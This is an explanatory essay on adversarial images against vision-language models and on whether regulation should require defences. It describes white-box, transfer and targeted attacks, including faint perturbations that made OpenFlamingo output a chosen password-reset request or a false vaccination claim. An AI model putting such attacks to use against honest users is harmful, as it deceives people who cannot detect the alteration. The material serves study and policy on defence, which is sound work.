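# Should defences against adversarial images be required in every deployed multimodal AI model?

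## How an altered image misleads a model, and what a requirement could demand

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text, for example by captioning a photograph or answering a question about a chart. Vision-language models are a type of multimodal foundation model, a large general-purpose model that takes more than one kind of input, such as text, images or audio. An adversarial image is one that someone has deliberately altered so that a model misreads it, often through changes too faint for a person to notice.

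Researchers have studied adversarial images in simpler image classifiers for more than a decade. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Schlarmann and Hein (2023) attacked OpenFlamingo, an open vision-language model. They made barely visible changes to photographs that caused the model to produce captions they had chosen in advance, such as "Please reset your password". They concluded that countermeasures "should be used by any deployed multi-modal foundation model". The defences a rule could sensibly require depend on how these attacks work.

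### From pixels to text

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a dog to LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model often used in this research, and asks what the picture shows. According to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026), the model consists of a 24-layer vision encoder that takes 336×336-pixel images, a language model called Vicuna-7B, and a connector between them.

The photograph reaches the model as a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, stored as whole numbers. The whole picture comes to 338,688 numbers. The vision encoder turns these into vectors, or ordered lists of numbers, that the language model can use. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes the usual steps. The encoder cuts the image into small square patches (LLaVA-1.5 has 576, each 14 pixels wide) and converts each patch into a vector. A stack of network layers then repeatedly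 updates each patch's vector using all the others, until the vectors carry information about the whole scene as well as the local detail.

The encoder's output is then projected into a form the language model can use. The first LLaVA model, described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), did this with a single matrix multiplication, H = W·Z. Here Z is the encoder's output, W is a matrix learned in training, and H is a sequence of "visual tokens", each a vector of the same length as those the language model uses for words. The language model takes in the visual tokens along with the user's question and produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes the probability of every possible next token, given the image and the text so far.

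The language model answers questions about the dog from the encoder's output and never receives the pixels. If that output resembles the encoding of a bus, no later part of the model has the picture to check it against. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found that altered images cause harm mainly through their effect on the encoder, even when the attacker has prepared the image against the whole model. The encoder is also a small part of the model, with between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in the four open models that Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) examined in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*.

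Designs vary. In OpenFlamingo, the language model has extra layers that draw on the encoder's output as it generates each token. According to *Scope* (2025), a few model families take their visual encodings directly from the language model's embedding space.

Many developers start from CLIP, a vision encoder that comes with a matching text encoder, instead of training an encoder from scratch. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) explains that CLIP learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions. Training pushed the vectors for an image and its own caption towards the same direction, and pushed mismatched pairs apart. To classify a picture, CLIP compares its vector with the vectors for "a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat" and so on, and picks the one at the smallest angle. Because CLIP's encodings already line up with language, they suit a language model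 well. *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025) describes encoders trained this way as the most common choice, and reports that many newer models use a variant called SigLIP. Liu and colleagues kept CLIP's weights frozen throughout LLaVA's training, so LLaVA inherited any weakness CLIP had.

### Why a faint change goes a long way

Researchers limit the attacker with a perturbation budget, ε, which is the most any pixel value may change, written as a fraction of the 0–255 brightness scale. At ε = 4/255, a value of 120 may become anything from 116 to 124. At 1/255, it must stay between 119 and 121. The rule is written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where δ is the altered image minus the original and ‖δ‖∞ is the size of the largest change to any single value. The budget does not limit how many values change, so an attacker may change all 338,688 of them.

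The oldest explanation still in wide use relies mainly on that last fact. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) considered a single unit that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If every input moves by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the total, the total rises by ε × m × n, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. The change to the total therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel changes only slightly.

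Suppose, for illustration, that pixel values run from 0 to 1, every weight has a size of 0.01, and each pixel value in the dog photograph changes by 4/255. The coordinated change shifts the sum by about 53. Random noise of the same strength typically shifts it by about 0.09, because its upward and downward effects mostly cancel. So a model can cope well with a grainy photograph and still fail on a deliberately altered one that looks cleaner.

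A real encoder is far more complex than one weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) says that no explanation is widely accepted and proposes that the weakness arises because networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions, which makes the concepts overlap. In this account, an attacker can slightly change many unrelated concepts so that the effects add up on a single target. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, showed in small artificial networks that this overlap is enough to create the weakness, though they do not think it is the only cause. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) still calls the origin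 of adversarial examples an open area of research. Because the cause is unsettled, most evidence about a large model's resistance has to come from attacking it and counting the failures.

Small changes to an image can make an undefended encoder get nearly all its answers wrong. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) used CLIP's encodings to judge which of two pictures looks more like a third. CLIP matched human judgements 81.7% of the time, but 0.0% of the time after changes to the third picture within 4/255. Random guessing would score 50%, so the attack did more than blur the third picture's encoding. It moved that encoding closer to the wrong picture's every time. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) reports that a smaller CLIP model's accuracy on photographs of pets fell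 from 87.4% to 1.0% after changes within 1/255.

### What the attacker has, wants and knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can therefore calculate how each pixel affects the output. Anyone can do this with an open model. In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares an image on open models and then uses it on a model whose weights they lack. This can work because, as Goodfellow and colleagues noted, different networks often misclassify the same altered image. Stevinson and colleagues link this to how similarly two networks arrange their concepts. In their artificial networks, the share of attacks that transferred rose from 5% to 98% as the arrangements converged. In practice, an attack can fall between the two types because, as Zini and colleagues point out, an attacker may have the weights of an open encoder that is also used in someone else's product.

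A targeted attack seeks a particular output, such as a false warning or a web address, while an untargeted attack seeks any error and is far easier. Zini and colleagues made all four of their models misdescribe images at least 93% of the time, but they got the description of a chosen, usually unrelated picture only about 2% to 47% of the time, depending on the model and budget. Their budgets, from roughly 13/255 to 51/255, were also much larger than Schlarmann and Hein's. Success also depends on the target. With OpenFlamingo at 1/255, the password sentence appeared in 52% of attempts and a longer false claim about vaccination in 4%. At 4/255, those figures rose to 100% and 84%.

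How well a defence works also depends on what the attacker knows about it. An adaptive attack is designed with the defence in mind, and it can defeat a defence that did well against other attacks. Xing and colleagues, who propose a defence that works on each image as it arrives, acknowledge that adaptive attacks have got round earlier defences of that type. The term "black-box" can be misleading because researchers use it differently. Malik and colleagues used it when they tested one set of defences against an attacker who had the model's weights but did not know what the user did to each image beforehand, while many researchers use it only for attackers without the weights.

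### Defences, and how to score them

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial images made during training, so that it learns to read them correctly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work follows:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

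Here x is an image, y the correct answer, θ the model's weights, and L the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse. The inner maximisation represents the attacker, who looks for the change δ within the budget that increases the loss most for each image. The outer minimisation represents the developer, who adjusts the weights to keep this worst-case loss low on average across the training images (𝔼 denotes this average). Training alternates between the two. For a vision-language model, Malik and colleagues let y be a whole sentence and let L measure how improbable that sentence is under the model, given the image and the prompt. Adversarial fine-tuning applies the same idea briefly to a model that has already had ordinary training.

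Searching for the worst-case alteration takes a lot of computation, but training on random noise is not an effective substitute. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a network that misread 89.4% of altered handwritten digits. Adversarial training cut that error rate to 17.9%, whereas training on randomly perturbed digits left it at 86% or higher.

Mądry and colleagues stress that a low worst-case loss guarantees that no change within the budget can fool the model. In practice, training can only approximate the worst case, so a better search may still find a change that works. The guarantee also doesn't cover changes outside the budget.

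Input preprocessing alters each image before the model receives it, for example by compressing it, blurring it or adding noise, to try to disrupt the attack. The model does not need retraining, but an attacker who knows about the alteration can design the attack to account for it.

The evidence on all of these defences uses two scores. Clean accuracy is performance on unaltered inputs, and robust accuracy is performance on inputs altered by a stated attack within a stated budget. On OK-VQA, a set of questions about photographs, OpenFlamingo's clean accuracy was 34.7% and its robust accuracy at a budget of 1/255 was 1.9%. Robust accuracy depends on the attack used. One of Mądry and colleagues' networks, trained to resist attack, scored 46% against their strongest white-box attack and 64% against transfer attacks. It also depends on how long the attack runs, so a developer can get a better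 score by stopping the test early. In a trial on 100 images at 1/255, Schlarmann and Hein's targeted attack succeeded 12% of the time after 100 steps and 83% after 5,000.

An image has no single right caption, so researchers score captions with CIDEr, which measures how well a caption matches ones that people wrote. It counts shared runs of words and gives rarer ones more weight. Scores start at 0 and have no fixed ceiling. In 2023 the best model scored 155.1 on COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. When Schlarmann and Hein shuffled human captions among the wrong pictures, the average score was about 3. OpenFlamingo scored 84.0 on clean images, 9.6 on images altered by up to 1/255 and 1.7 at 4/255, which is worse than the shuffled captions. CIDEr measures how wrong a caption is but is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. For a photograph of a giraffe, "A dog on a sofa" and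 a link to a fraudulent website could both score near zero.

### Who gets hurt

Altered images cause two different problems. In one, the user is the attacker and alters an image to get a model to produce something its developer forbids. In the other, an honest user gives the model an image from somebody else, perhaps from a website or an email, and the stranger who altered the image controls the model's answer.

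Schlarmann and Hein kept to such small perturbation budgets because they were considering attacks on honest users. People who misuse a model themselves have no reason to hide the alteration, and experiments on that problem often allow 16/255 or more. An image from a stranger has to look ordinary, or the person who receives it may become suspicious. The case for a requirement rests mainly on attacks against honest users, because they have not consented to the attack and have no practical way to notice it.

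### What a rule could ask for

A technique requirement names a defence that developers must use, such as an adversarially trained vision encoder. An inspector can check it fairly easily, but a developer could comply with a weak version, and attackers can learn from the published rule which defence to prepare for. A performance requirement sets a result to reach, such as a minimum robust accuracy at 4/255, and lets developers choose the method. Someone must still choose the attack, the perturbation budget and the amount of computation used in the test, and the OpenFlamingo figures above show how much the result depends on those choices. A process requirement prescribes steps such as testing the model against adaptive attacks and disclosing the results. It is easy to adapt to new attacks, but a developer can satisfy it with a model that fails the tests. Schlarmann and Hein's sentence is closest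 to a technique requirement, though it doesn't name the technique.

The words "any" and "deployed" in their sentence would also help decide how far such a rule reaches. "Any" covers both a hospital's system and a hobbyist's captioning tool. It also covers models that only process pictures their own operator took, where a stranger has little chance to plant an image. "Deployed" does not specify who must provide the defence. If a company builds a product on an open model with a frozen CLIP encoder, the weakness began with the encoder's publisher, passed through the model's developer, and reaches the public through the company.

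"Multimodal" is broader than the experiment behind the recommendation, which covered only images and one family of models. The *Survey of Adversarial Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) also covers attacks through other kinds of input. Read literally, a rule for multimodal models would have to cover sound too, and training an encoder to resist altered pixels does not protect a model against altered recordings.

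## The case for requiring defences in every deployed model

The broadest rule would require developers to defend every deployed vision-language model against altered images, whatever its use. The case for it starts with Schlarmann and Hein's experiment on OpenFlamingo.

### The experiment behind the claim

Schlarmann and Hein tested the strongest version of OpenFlamingo available in 2023, which has 9 billion parameters and a CLIP encoder. They assumed the attacker had the model's weights. Image changes within 1/255 ruined the model's caption scores. They made it describe a herd of grazing horses as a giraffe trying to drink from a bucket, and a plane taking off as the actor Abe Vigoda watching the Super Bowl.

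A sighted user would notice mistakes like those. The targeted attacks are more worrying, because the attacker picks a sentence that the user might believe. The request to reset a password worked on about half of the images at 1/255 and on all of them at 4/255. The longer claim, that a person had suffered severe side effects after vaccination, rarely worked at 1/255 but usually did at 4/255. An attacker who ran more steps could probably do better. Schlarmann and Hein stopped these attacks after 500 steps for lack of computing power, and in their 100-image trial the success rate was 56% at that point and still rising.

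The attack also grew stronger when the attacker controlled several images. OpenFlamingo can be given a few example pictures with captions before it describes a new one. With four examples, the password text appeared 53.2% of the time at 1/255 when only the new picture was altered, and 86% of the time when the examples were altered too. An assistant that reads a web page may be similarly vulnerable if one stranger supplied every picture on it.

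Schlarmann and Hein named two groups of possible victims: people with impaired vision who rely on a model to describe their surroundings, and readers of news articles that a model has written from pictures. On VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, an attack at 1/255 reduced accuracy from 17.94% to 3.05%. The model was of little use for this task even before the attack, and a stranger can seldom alter a photograph that a blind person has just taken. An attack is more likely to reach blind users through pictures on websites and in messages, and they cannot check the model's description against the picture. In the news example, one altered image could mislead thousands of readers who never used the model.

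### Why the burden would fall on developers

Most honest users cannot notice the attack. They also did not choose the model inside the product they use, or its vision encoder, and they cannot retrain either. Schlarmann and Hein add that people may believe a false answer because the model's other answers are generally reliable. If so, the attack could do more harm as models improve.

Developers can defend their models against adversarial images, but they have weak reasons to. If an altered image makes a model give someone a link to a fraudulent website, the person who follows it bears the loss and may never find out that the image was altered, so the developer may not even receive a complaint. Customers can easily compare models on ordinary tasks but rarely see figures for accuracy under attack. A developer that gives up some accuracy on ordinary images for protection therefore looks worse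 than its rivals. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, calls this loss of accuracy a "robustness tax". A model with one of the best defences of 2022 scored 84% on unaltered photographs from ImageNet, a standard test for image classifiers, and undefended models had reached that level four years earlier. If a rule required every developer to accept the lower accuracy, none would lose customers by being the first to do so.

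Adding a partial defence also takes fairly little computing. Fine-tuning an encoder takes far less than training a model from scratch, and some defences don't need fine-tuning. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) describes one that leaves the encoders unchanged and may suit systems already in use. Partial protection has some value because it makes attacks harder. According to FAR.AI's researchers, work on defences for image classifiers had forced attackers to use more sophisticated methods or make larger changes to images. Larger changes are easier for an honest user to notice.

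### One encoder, many products

Weaknesses can spread because developers reuse each other's work. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that most of the models it compared, including Molmo and the LLaVA series, use the same CLIP encoder from OpenAI. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) notes that LLaVA-1.5 and other popular models are common starting points for more sophisticated ones, so their shortcomings matter beyond the original models.

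Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, used public CLIP encoders to make a single pattern of changes, which they added to every test image. They then tested the images on nine encoders that they had not used to make the pattern. Averaged over eight sets of images, these encoders lost 75.6% of their original accuracy. Vision-language models were less affected, but their caption scores on COCO fell by 64.1% for BLIP-2, 53.3% for a smaller OpenFlamingo, and just under 30% for LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. The pattern could change each pixel value by up to 12/255, three times the larger limit used by Schlarmann and Hein, and the main tests counted any error as a success. The results are therefore stronger evidence that one weakness can affect many models than that an attacker can make many products give a chosen false answer without anyone noticing the change to the image.

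Other researchers found much less transfer. In *VEAttack* (2025), images prepared against the encoders of two models, mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL, seldom worked on other models, even at a perturbation size of 16/255. *Scope* reports that the Qwen-VL series started from a CLIP encoder, so encoders with a common origin are not necessarily vulnerable to the same images.

Developers cannot count on differences between models for protection against adversarial images. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, point out that most earlier studies assumed the victim's encoder was the same as the attacker's or very similar. They suggest that attacks often fail on other models because models rely on different parts of a picture. When they compared the fifth of image patches that mattered most to LLaVA with the fifth that mattered most to a CLIP encoder, the overlap (patches in both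 groups divided by patches in either) was 0.112, about the same as for two random selections of that size. Their own attack still transferred to other models better than earlier attacks did.

The shared-encoder argument is also becoming less relevant to the largest models, because defending CLIP would not protect a model that does not contain it. *Frontier Vision-Language Models* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey since updated to cover 2026, reports that leading developers increasingly train a single network on text, images and other inputs together instead of attaching a vision encoder to a language model. Its examples include Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

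But Li and colleagues also found that a small number of model families now lead the field, so a weakness in one of them could still reach many products. Reuse is a good reason to place a duty on the publishers of popular encoders and models, but a weaker reason to place one on every company that deploys a model.

### The comparison with ordinary software

Governments have made a similar argument about ordinary software. In April 2023, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and nine other agencies published guidance asking manufacturers to build security into their products from the start. CISA linked the guidance to the US National Cybersecurity Strategy, which stated that "end users bear too great a burden for mitigating cyber risks". Eight more agencies signed an updated version of the guidance that October.

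The update, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Overview* reproduces, explicitly covers AI models. The agencies want products to resist common attacks as sold, at no extra charge, "like seatbelts are included in all new cars". They would make manufacturers responsible because a few manufacturers can protect all their customers, who often lack the money, time and expertise to do the security work themselves. They also criticise "hardening guides", which leave customers to make a product safe by following instructions. A model developer that only advised companies to screen incoming pictures would similarly leave the work to its customers.

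The comparison is less helpful on what developers should do. Some software flaws have a remedy that removes a whole class of attack. For example, the agencies recommend parameterised queries, which keep a user's text separate from a database's commands so that the text cannot run as a command. Altered images have no comparable remedy. In 2023, FAR.AI's researchers knew of no machine learning system for a non-trivial task that had ever withstood a well-resourced attack. Supporters of a requirement can reply that the agencies accept that products built to their principles will still have vulnerabilities, and that they value measures that make attacks harder.

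The guidance is also voluntary, and the agencies acknowledge that smaller manufacturers may struggle to follow much of it. This weakens the case for making it a requirement for every model.

Lai and Spring, two CISA officials, came close to Schlarmann and Hein's call for defences in "any" deployed model. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, they wrote that the agency would keep urging secure design for "every model, every system, every time". They listed adversarial inputs among the problems that remain after developers have followed ordinary security practice. But they gave ordinary security priority, partly because an attacker who breaks into the surrounding system can change the model's output without an adversarial input. This ranking makes sense if the attacker is trying to get into a company's system. It works less well for protecting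 honest users, since a stranger can post an altered picture without breaking into anything.

### From "vulnerable" to "must"

Schlarmann and Hein showed that one open model was vulnerable to an attacker who had its weights. They did not test a defence or propose a law. Their sentence about "any deployed" model is in the abstract, and in their conclusion they call for more research into protection.

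A model's vulnerability justifies a countermeasure only if someone is likely to exploit it and the countermeasure prevents more harm than it causes. A defence that makes a model less accurate on ordinary pictures affects people every day, including the blind users it is meant to protect, while attacks may be rare. Suppose a defence makes a model misread one extra ordinary picture in 100 and stops half of all attacks. If attackers have altered one picture in 10,000, the defence causes about 200 ordinary mistakes for each attack it stops. It is then worth having only if a successful attack does more than 200 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, which might be true of stealing a bank password but not of producing a silly caption.

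The defence can also be outside the model. FAR.AI's researchers, writing about AI systems that help train or check other AI systems, were more hopeful about designs that tolerate a vulnerable component than about making every component robust. A company could similarly accept that its model will sometimes misread an image and limit the consequences.

Even if developers should defend their models, it does not follow that the law should require them to. A legal duty achieves little if developers would defend their models anyway, or if regulators cannot tell a working defence from a token one. A duty that covers every model must also be justified where the risk is low. Supporters can reasonably reply that the publisher of a general-purpose model does not know where it will be used. An encoder released for research may later become part of a medical product whose seller cannot fix the encoder.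 But this does not explain why a company that knows exactly where its images come from should have the same duty.

Schlarmann and Hein consider the availability of open models important for developing better security. A requirement that discouraged small groups from releasing models could slow that work.

Most of these premises are empirical. Evidence can show how easily attackers can reach deployed models, how well defences work against attackers who know about them, how much they reduce accuracy and whether developers already use them. But the claim that people should not have to bear a harm they can neither see nor prevent is moral. It gives developers some responsibility whatever the experimental results, but does not settle whether they should meet it by changing the model.

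### Calls for a duty since 2025

Researchers continue to call for protection before deployment. Huang and colleagues want practical defences in place before CLIP encoders and the models built on them become widespread in safety-critical settings. The 2025 survey *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* cites successful attacks on MiniGPT-4 and BLIP-2 as evidence that models need stronger security before people use them in practice.

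Governments and standards bodies have come closer to stating a general duty. Under the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), developers and the organisations that deploy their systems "shall" ensure that those systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks". The government reported that 80% of respondents to its consultation endorsed the proposed intervention. The code is voluntary, however, so "shall" marks only what an organisation must do to comply with it.

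ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, repeats the provision. It defines an adversarial attack broadly enough to include altered images, and it excludes systems that academics build only for research and will not deploy. Its scope is close to Schlarmann and Hein's "any deployed" model, but wider because it covers AI systems of every kind.

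But the provision doesn't specify a defence or a level of resistance. ETSI also lets the organisations that run AI systems consider cost and their own risk tolerance when choosing safeguards. If a developer cannot resolve a threat, it must tell those organisations, and they must tell their users. A developer that assessed and disclosed the risk might therefore argue that it had met the standard, even if its model still misreads some altered images.

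## The case for requiring results, in proportion to risk

Some people who accept that developers owe honest users protection think the law should require a result, let developers choose how to achieve it, and set stricter requirements where an attack could do more harm. They would object to a rule that requires a specific defence or treats every product alike. Most of them write about regulation in general, so their arguments need some adapting to apply to adversarial images.

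### Who holds this view

Scholars of regulation usually call technique requirements "design standards" and performance requirements "performance standards". Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, gives an emissions limit as an example of a performance standard in *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017). A factory must keep its pollution below a set level but may choose how.

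Governments have long said they prefer performance standards. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* requires members to write product rules "in terms of performance rather than design or descriptive characteristics" wherever appropriate. In a 2011 executive order on regulation, President Obama told US agencies to use performance standards whenever feasible, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*.

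The idea that requirements should increase with risk comes from risk-based regulation. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) recommends this approach, which targets the activities that "pose the highest risk" and so reduces the burden on others. It cites the European Commission's proposed AI Act, which placed almost no requirements on low- or minimal-risk systems.

The US standards agency, NIST (2025), applies similar reasoning to attacks on AI. It says organisations "may need to accept trade-offs" between accuracy and robustness, and expects the right choice to depend on the system and its use. But NIST proposes no legal duty and deliberately leaves open how organisations should decide what to deploy.

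Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, want a legal duty whose strength matches the potential harm. However, they doubt that regulators can govern AI through "one-size-fits-all design standards or even uniform performance tests". They would mainly impose a process requirement, under which firms must find, test and manage the risks of their own systems. So people who agree that a rule should not name a specific defence still disagree about whether it should set a pass mark.

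### Why not name a defence?

A rule that requires a named technique can go out of date. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, points out that design standards choose one technology for every business and often discourage or outlaw better ones. Suppose a rule written in 2023 had required every vision-language model to use an adversarially trained CLIP encoder. Developers who now train a single network on text and images together would have to add a part they do not need or ask for an exemption.

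The technique might also not work. NIST warns that new defences often look very powerful until researchers try attacks that the designers did not foresee. It adds that adversarial training may become prohibitively expensive as models combine more types of input, and that a defence built for one type is unlikely to withstand attacks on several at once. Some versions of the technique can even make a model worse.

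Firms can also comply with a technique rule without protecting their models well. "Adversarial training" could mean thorough training against changes of 4/255, or a brief run against a weak attack at 1/255, and both would satisfy the rule. Coglianese and Crum describe a similar problem with a ban on using race as an input to an AI model. The model can still learn to discriminate by using postal codes, because the ban restricts an input rather than the harmful output.

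They generally object to prescriptive rules but accept them where the right response is clear, such as a rule that a chatbot should give details of a crisis line when someone asks how to harm themselves. No defence against altered images is yet dependable enough to be prescribed in this way.

### Why the duty should vary

NIST describes choosing a defence as a problem with two goals, accuracy and robustness. A developer can rule out any defence if another gives more robustness for the same accuracy, or more accuracy for the same robustness. Among the defences that remain, more accuracy means less robustness, and in most cases there is "no mathematically best trade-off". The developer has to consider the consequences of each kind of error.

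A rough calculation makes the comparison clearer. Leaving aside the cost of computing, a defence does more good than harm when

$$p \cdot s \cdot A > c \cdot E$$

Here p is the share of incoming images that would mislead the undefended model because an attacker has altered them, and s is the share of those attacks that the defence stops. A is the harm from a successful attack. c is the share of ordinary images that the defence causes the model to misread, and E is the harm from an ordinary mistake. In the earlier example, the defence causes 200 ordinary mistakes for each attack it stops, so A must be more than 200 times E.

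Whether to require a defence that reduces accuracy depends on how often strangers' images reach the model and how much worse an attacker's chosen error is than an accidental one. High stakes alone do not justify the requirement, because if every error is ten times as harmful, A and E both rise tenfold and the answer stays the same. If a defence does not reduce accuracy, c is zero, and the case for requiring it widely is much stronger.

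Coglianese and Crum also consider both the tool and where it is used. They compare regulation to a dog's leash, which matters more for a German shepherd than for a small dog, and more in a playground than in a wilderness. They suggest that policymakers start by asking, "What's the worst that can happen because of the AI?" A film recommender might lead customers to cancel their subscriptions, while a robotic delivery car might hurt someone on the road.

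### Three deployments compared

Suppose blind people use a photo-captioning tool to describe pictures on websites and in messages. Strangers supply most of the images. An ordinary mistake, such as naming the wrong breed of dog, usually does little harm, but an attacker who chooses the caption could send the user to a fraudulent website. That could easily do more than 200 times the harm of a poor caption, so a defence might be worthwhile even if it makes the captions somewhat less accurate.

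A proportionate rule could limit how often small changes to an image make the tool repeat an attacker's sentence or link. It should also set a minimum accuracy on unaltered images, because users depend on the captions every day. If a similar tool only sorts its owner's holiday photographs, there is little reason to require more than disclosure.

A radiology aid gets most of its images from the hospital's own scanners, though other clinics may send some. To alter a scan, an attacker would usually need an accomplice inside the hospital or a way into its systems. A missed tumour can be fatal, but it does about the same harm whether an attacker or an ordinary error caused it. If those harms are equal, the defence has to prevent more errors than it causes. A defence that spoiled 1% of ordinary scans and stopped half of all attacks would be worthwhile only if attackers had altered more than 2%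 of all scans.

A rule that forced hospitals to accept this loss could therefore harm patients. Coglianese and Crum note that AI can find tumours that well-trained radiologists miss, and the rule would sacrifice some of that benefit. They also recommend comparing an AI tool's mistakes with those of the system it would replace. For the radiology aid, a proportionate duty would prioritise accuracy on ordinary scans, require the hospital to protect scans from tampering, and require the developer to report how the model performs on altered scans. If patients could upload scans from home, more images would be outside the hospital's control, and the developer should have to do more.

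A **warehouse robot** gets its images from its own cameras, so a stranger can hardly change their pixel values without first breaking into the system. A mistake could injure a worker, but p is close to zero, so a defence against altered image files would prevent almost no injuries. A stranger could print a misleading pattern on a parcel, but that is a different attack from a faint change to an image file.

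A performance standard suits this case well. Coglianese and Crum think it reasonable to hold an AI-assisted car brake to the same test as any other brake. A regulator could similarly require the robot to stop for a person in its path, whatever its vision model outputs, without setting a standard for adversarial images.

The captioning tool would do the least harm of the three through an ordinary mistake, but it most needs protection against altered images. A law that sorts products only by general risk could put it in the lowest category and require nothing of it. The categories would protect honest users only if they took account of where a product's images come from.

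### Can anyone trust the test?

Requiring a result works only as well as the test used to measure it. Volkswagen evaded US limits on nitrogen oxides for seven years, even though the law expressly banned devices designed to defeat the emissions test. Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, recall a similar scandal in 1998, when makers of heavy diesel engines agreed to pay $83 million. If the official test for AI models used a known attack, a developer could pass without cheating by training against that attack, and still neglect others.

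AI also lacks widely accepted benchmarks. *A Comprehensive Review and Systematic Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Regulation Policies* (2023) argues that this makes outcomes hard to oversee, and that lenient performance-based rules could have catastrophic results. NIST agrees that benchmarks are lacking, and reports that researchers' results on defences routinely can't be compared because they come from different assumptions and methods.

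Even an honest firm can meet a narrow standard in a harmful way. Coglianese describes in The Regulatory Review how US regulators required child-resistant medicine containers. Adults struggled with them too, and many left them open, which increased the risk of poisoning. The equivalent for a captioning tool would be to caption every picture "an image", which would keep it from ever repeating an attacker's sentence but make it useless.

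Regulators eventually required containers that adults could open but children could not. NIST similarly advises measuring an AI model's accuracy and robustness together. That would rule out the useless captioning tool, but it would not show how a model performs under an attack nobody has thought of yet.

Specifying the test in more detail makes it harder to game but also gives developers less freedom. Coglianese and two colleagues, quoted in a Mercatus Center paper, see design and performance standards as two ends of a spectrum. A rule that models must "withstand adversarial attacks" leaves nearly everything unspecified. Requiring a minimum score against a named attack, with a perturbation limit of 4/255 and 5,000 steps, comes close to telling developers how to train their models.

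Supporters can reply that a regulator who requires a specific technique also needs a trustworthy test, to know which technique to require. This is a good answer to people who want a technique requirement, but not to Coglianese and Crum, who would rely mainly on process. Under their approach, a firm would have to identify possible failures, try to cause them, record what it did about them and perhaps let outside auditors check.

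Coglianese and Crum cite evidence that such rules can work. Toxic air pollution fell in US states that required firms to plan how to prevent it, and foodborne illness fell after food producers had to adopt safety plans. They add that good results are never guaranteed. It would be harder to tell whether a planning rule had reduced the harm from altered images, because victims may never learn what happened, whereas regulators can measure pollution and count illnesses. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017), Coglianese advises regulators to compare performance standards with the alternatives and to pay close attention to how they would enforce each one.

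### What about models with no fixed use?

A duty that depends on a model's use is hard to apply to the publisher of a general-purpose model, who cannot know how it will be used. In *Regulating Multifunctionality* (2025), Coglianese and Crum argue that AI's variety is already a problem for regulators and that general-purpose models make it worse. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) criticises risk-based rules more broadly for assuming that regulators can identify and list AI's harms in advance.

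That criticism is weaker here, because researchers have already described how altered images mislead models. But the publisher doesn't know the setting in which its model will be used, so a rule could divide the work. The publisher would test the model against several attacks and disclose the results. The company that deploys it, which knows where its images come from, would have to meet the standard for that use. Bronwyn Howell of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also starts from the problem of unknown harms. She concludes that rules should be "use-case specific rather than generic", according to HealthExec's *4 points crucial to the nimble regulation of GenAI*.

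Dividing the work helps only if the deploying company can choose a model that passes the test. If none does, the company cannot retrain one, so it must restrict the images it accepts, limit what the model can do, or abandon the product. Coglianese and Crum think the duties for a general-purpose model should reflect its wider range of tasks and potential harms. For a model that might be used almost anywhere, a proportionate duty could be nearly as strict as one that applied to every model.

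### Could "proportionate" mean nothing at all?

Fry (2025) argues in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* that scholars and officials do not agree on what "risk-based" means. They use the term for almost any system in which risk analysis and categories inform decisions. A developer could exploit this ambiguity by calling its own product low-risk. It has a strong incentive to do so because, as with ETSI's provision on risk tolerance, the organisation that decides how much risk to accept may not be the one that suffers the loss.

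One remedy is for the law to presume that any model which accepts strangers' images needs protection. Developers would be exempt only if they showed that their images come from a safe source. Regulators could then fill in the details. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) explains that regulations add detail to legislation, and voluntary standards add detail to regulations. In the EU, the law presumes that a firm complies if it follows standards from officially appointed bodies. Firms then know what "proportionate" means in practice, although they may aim only to meet a fixed standard.

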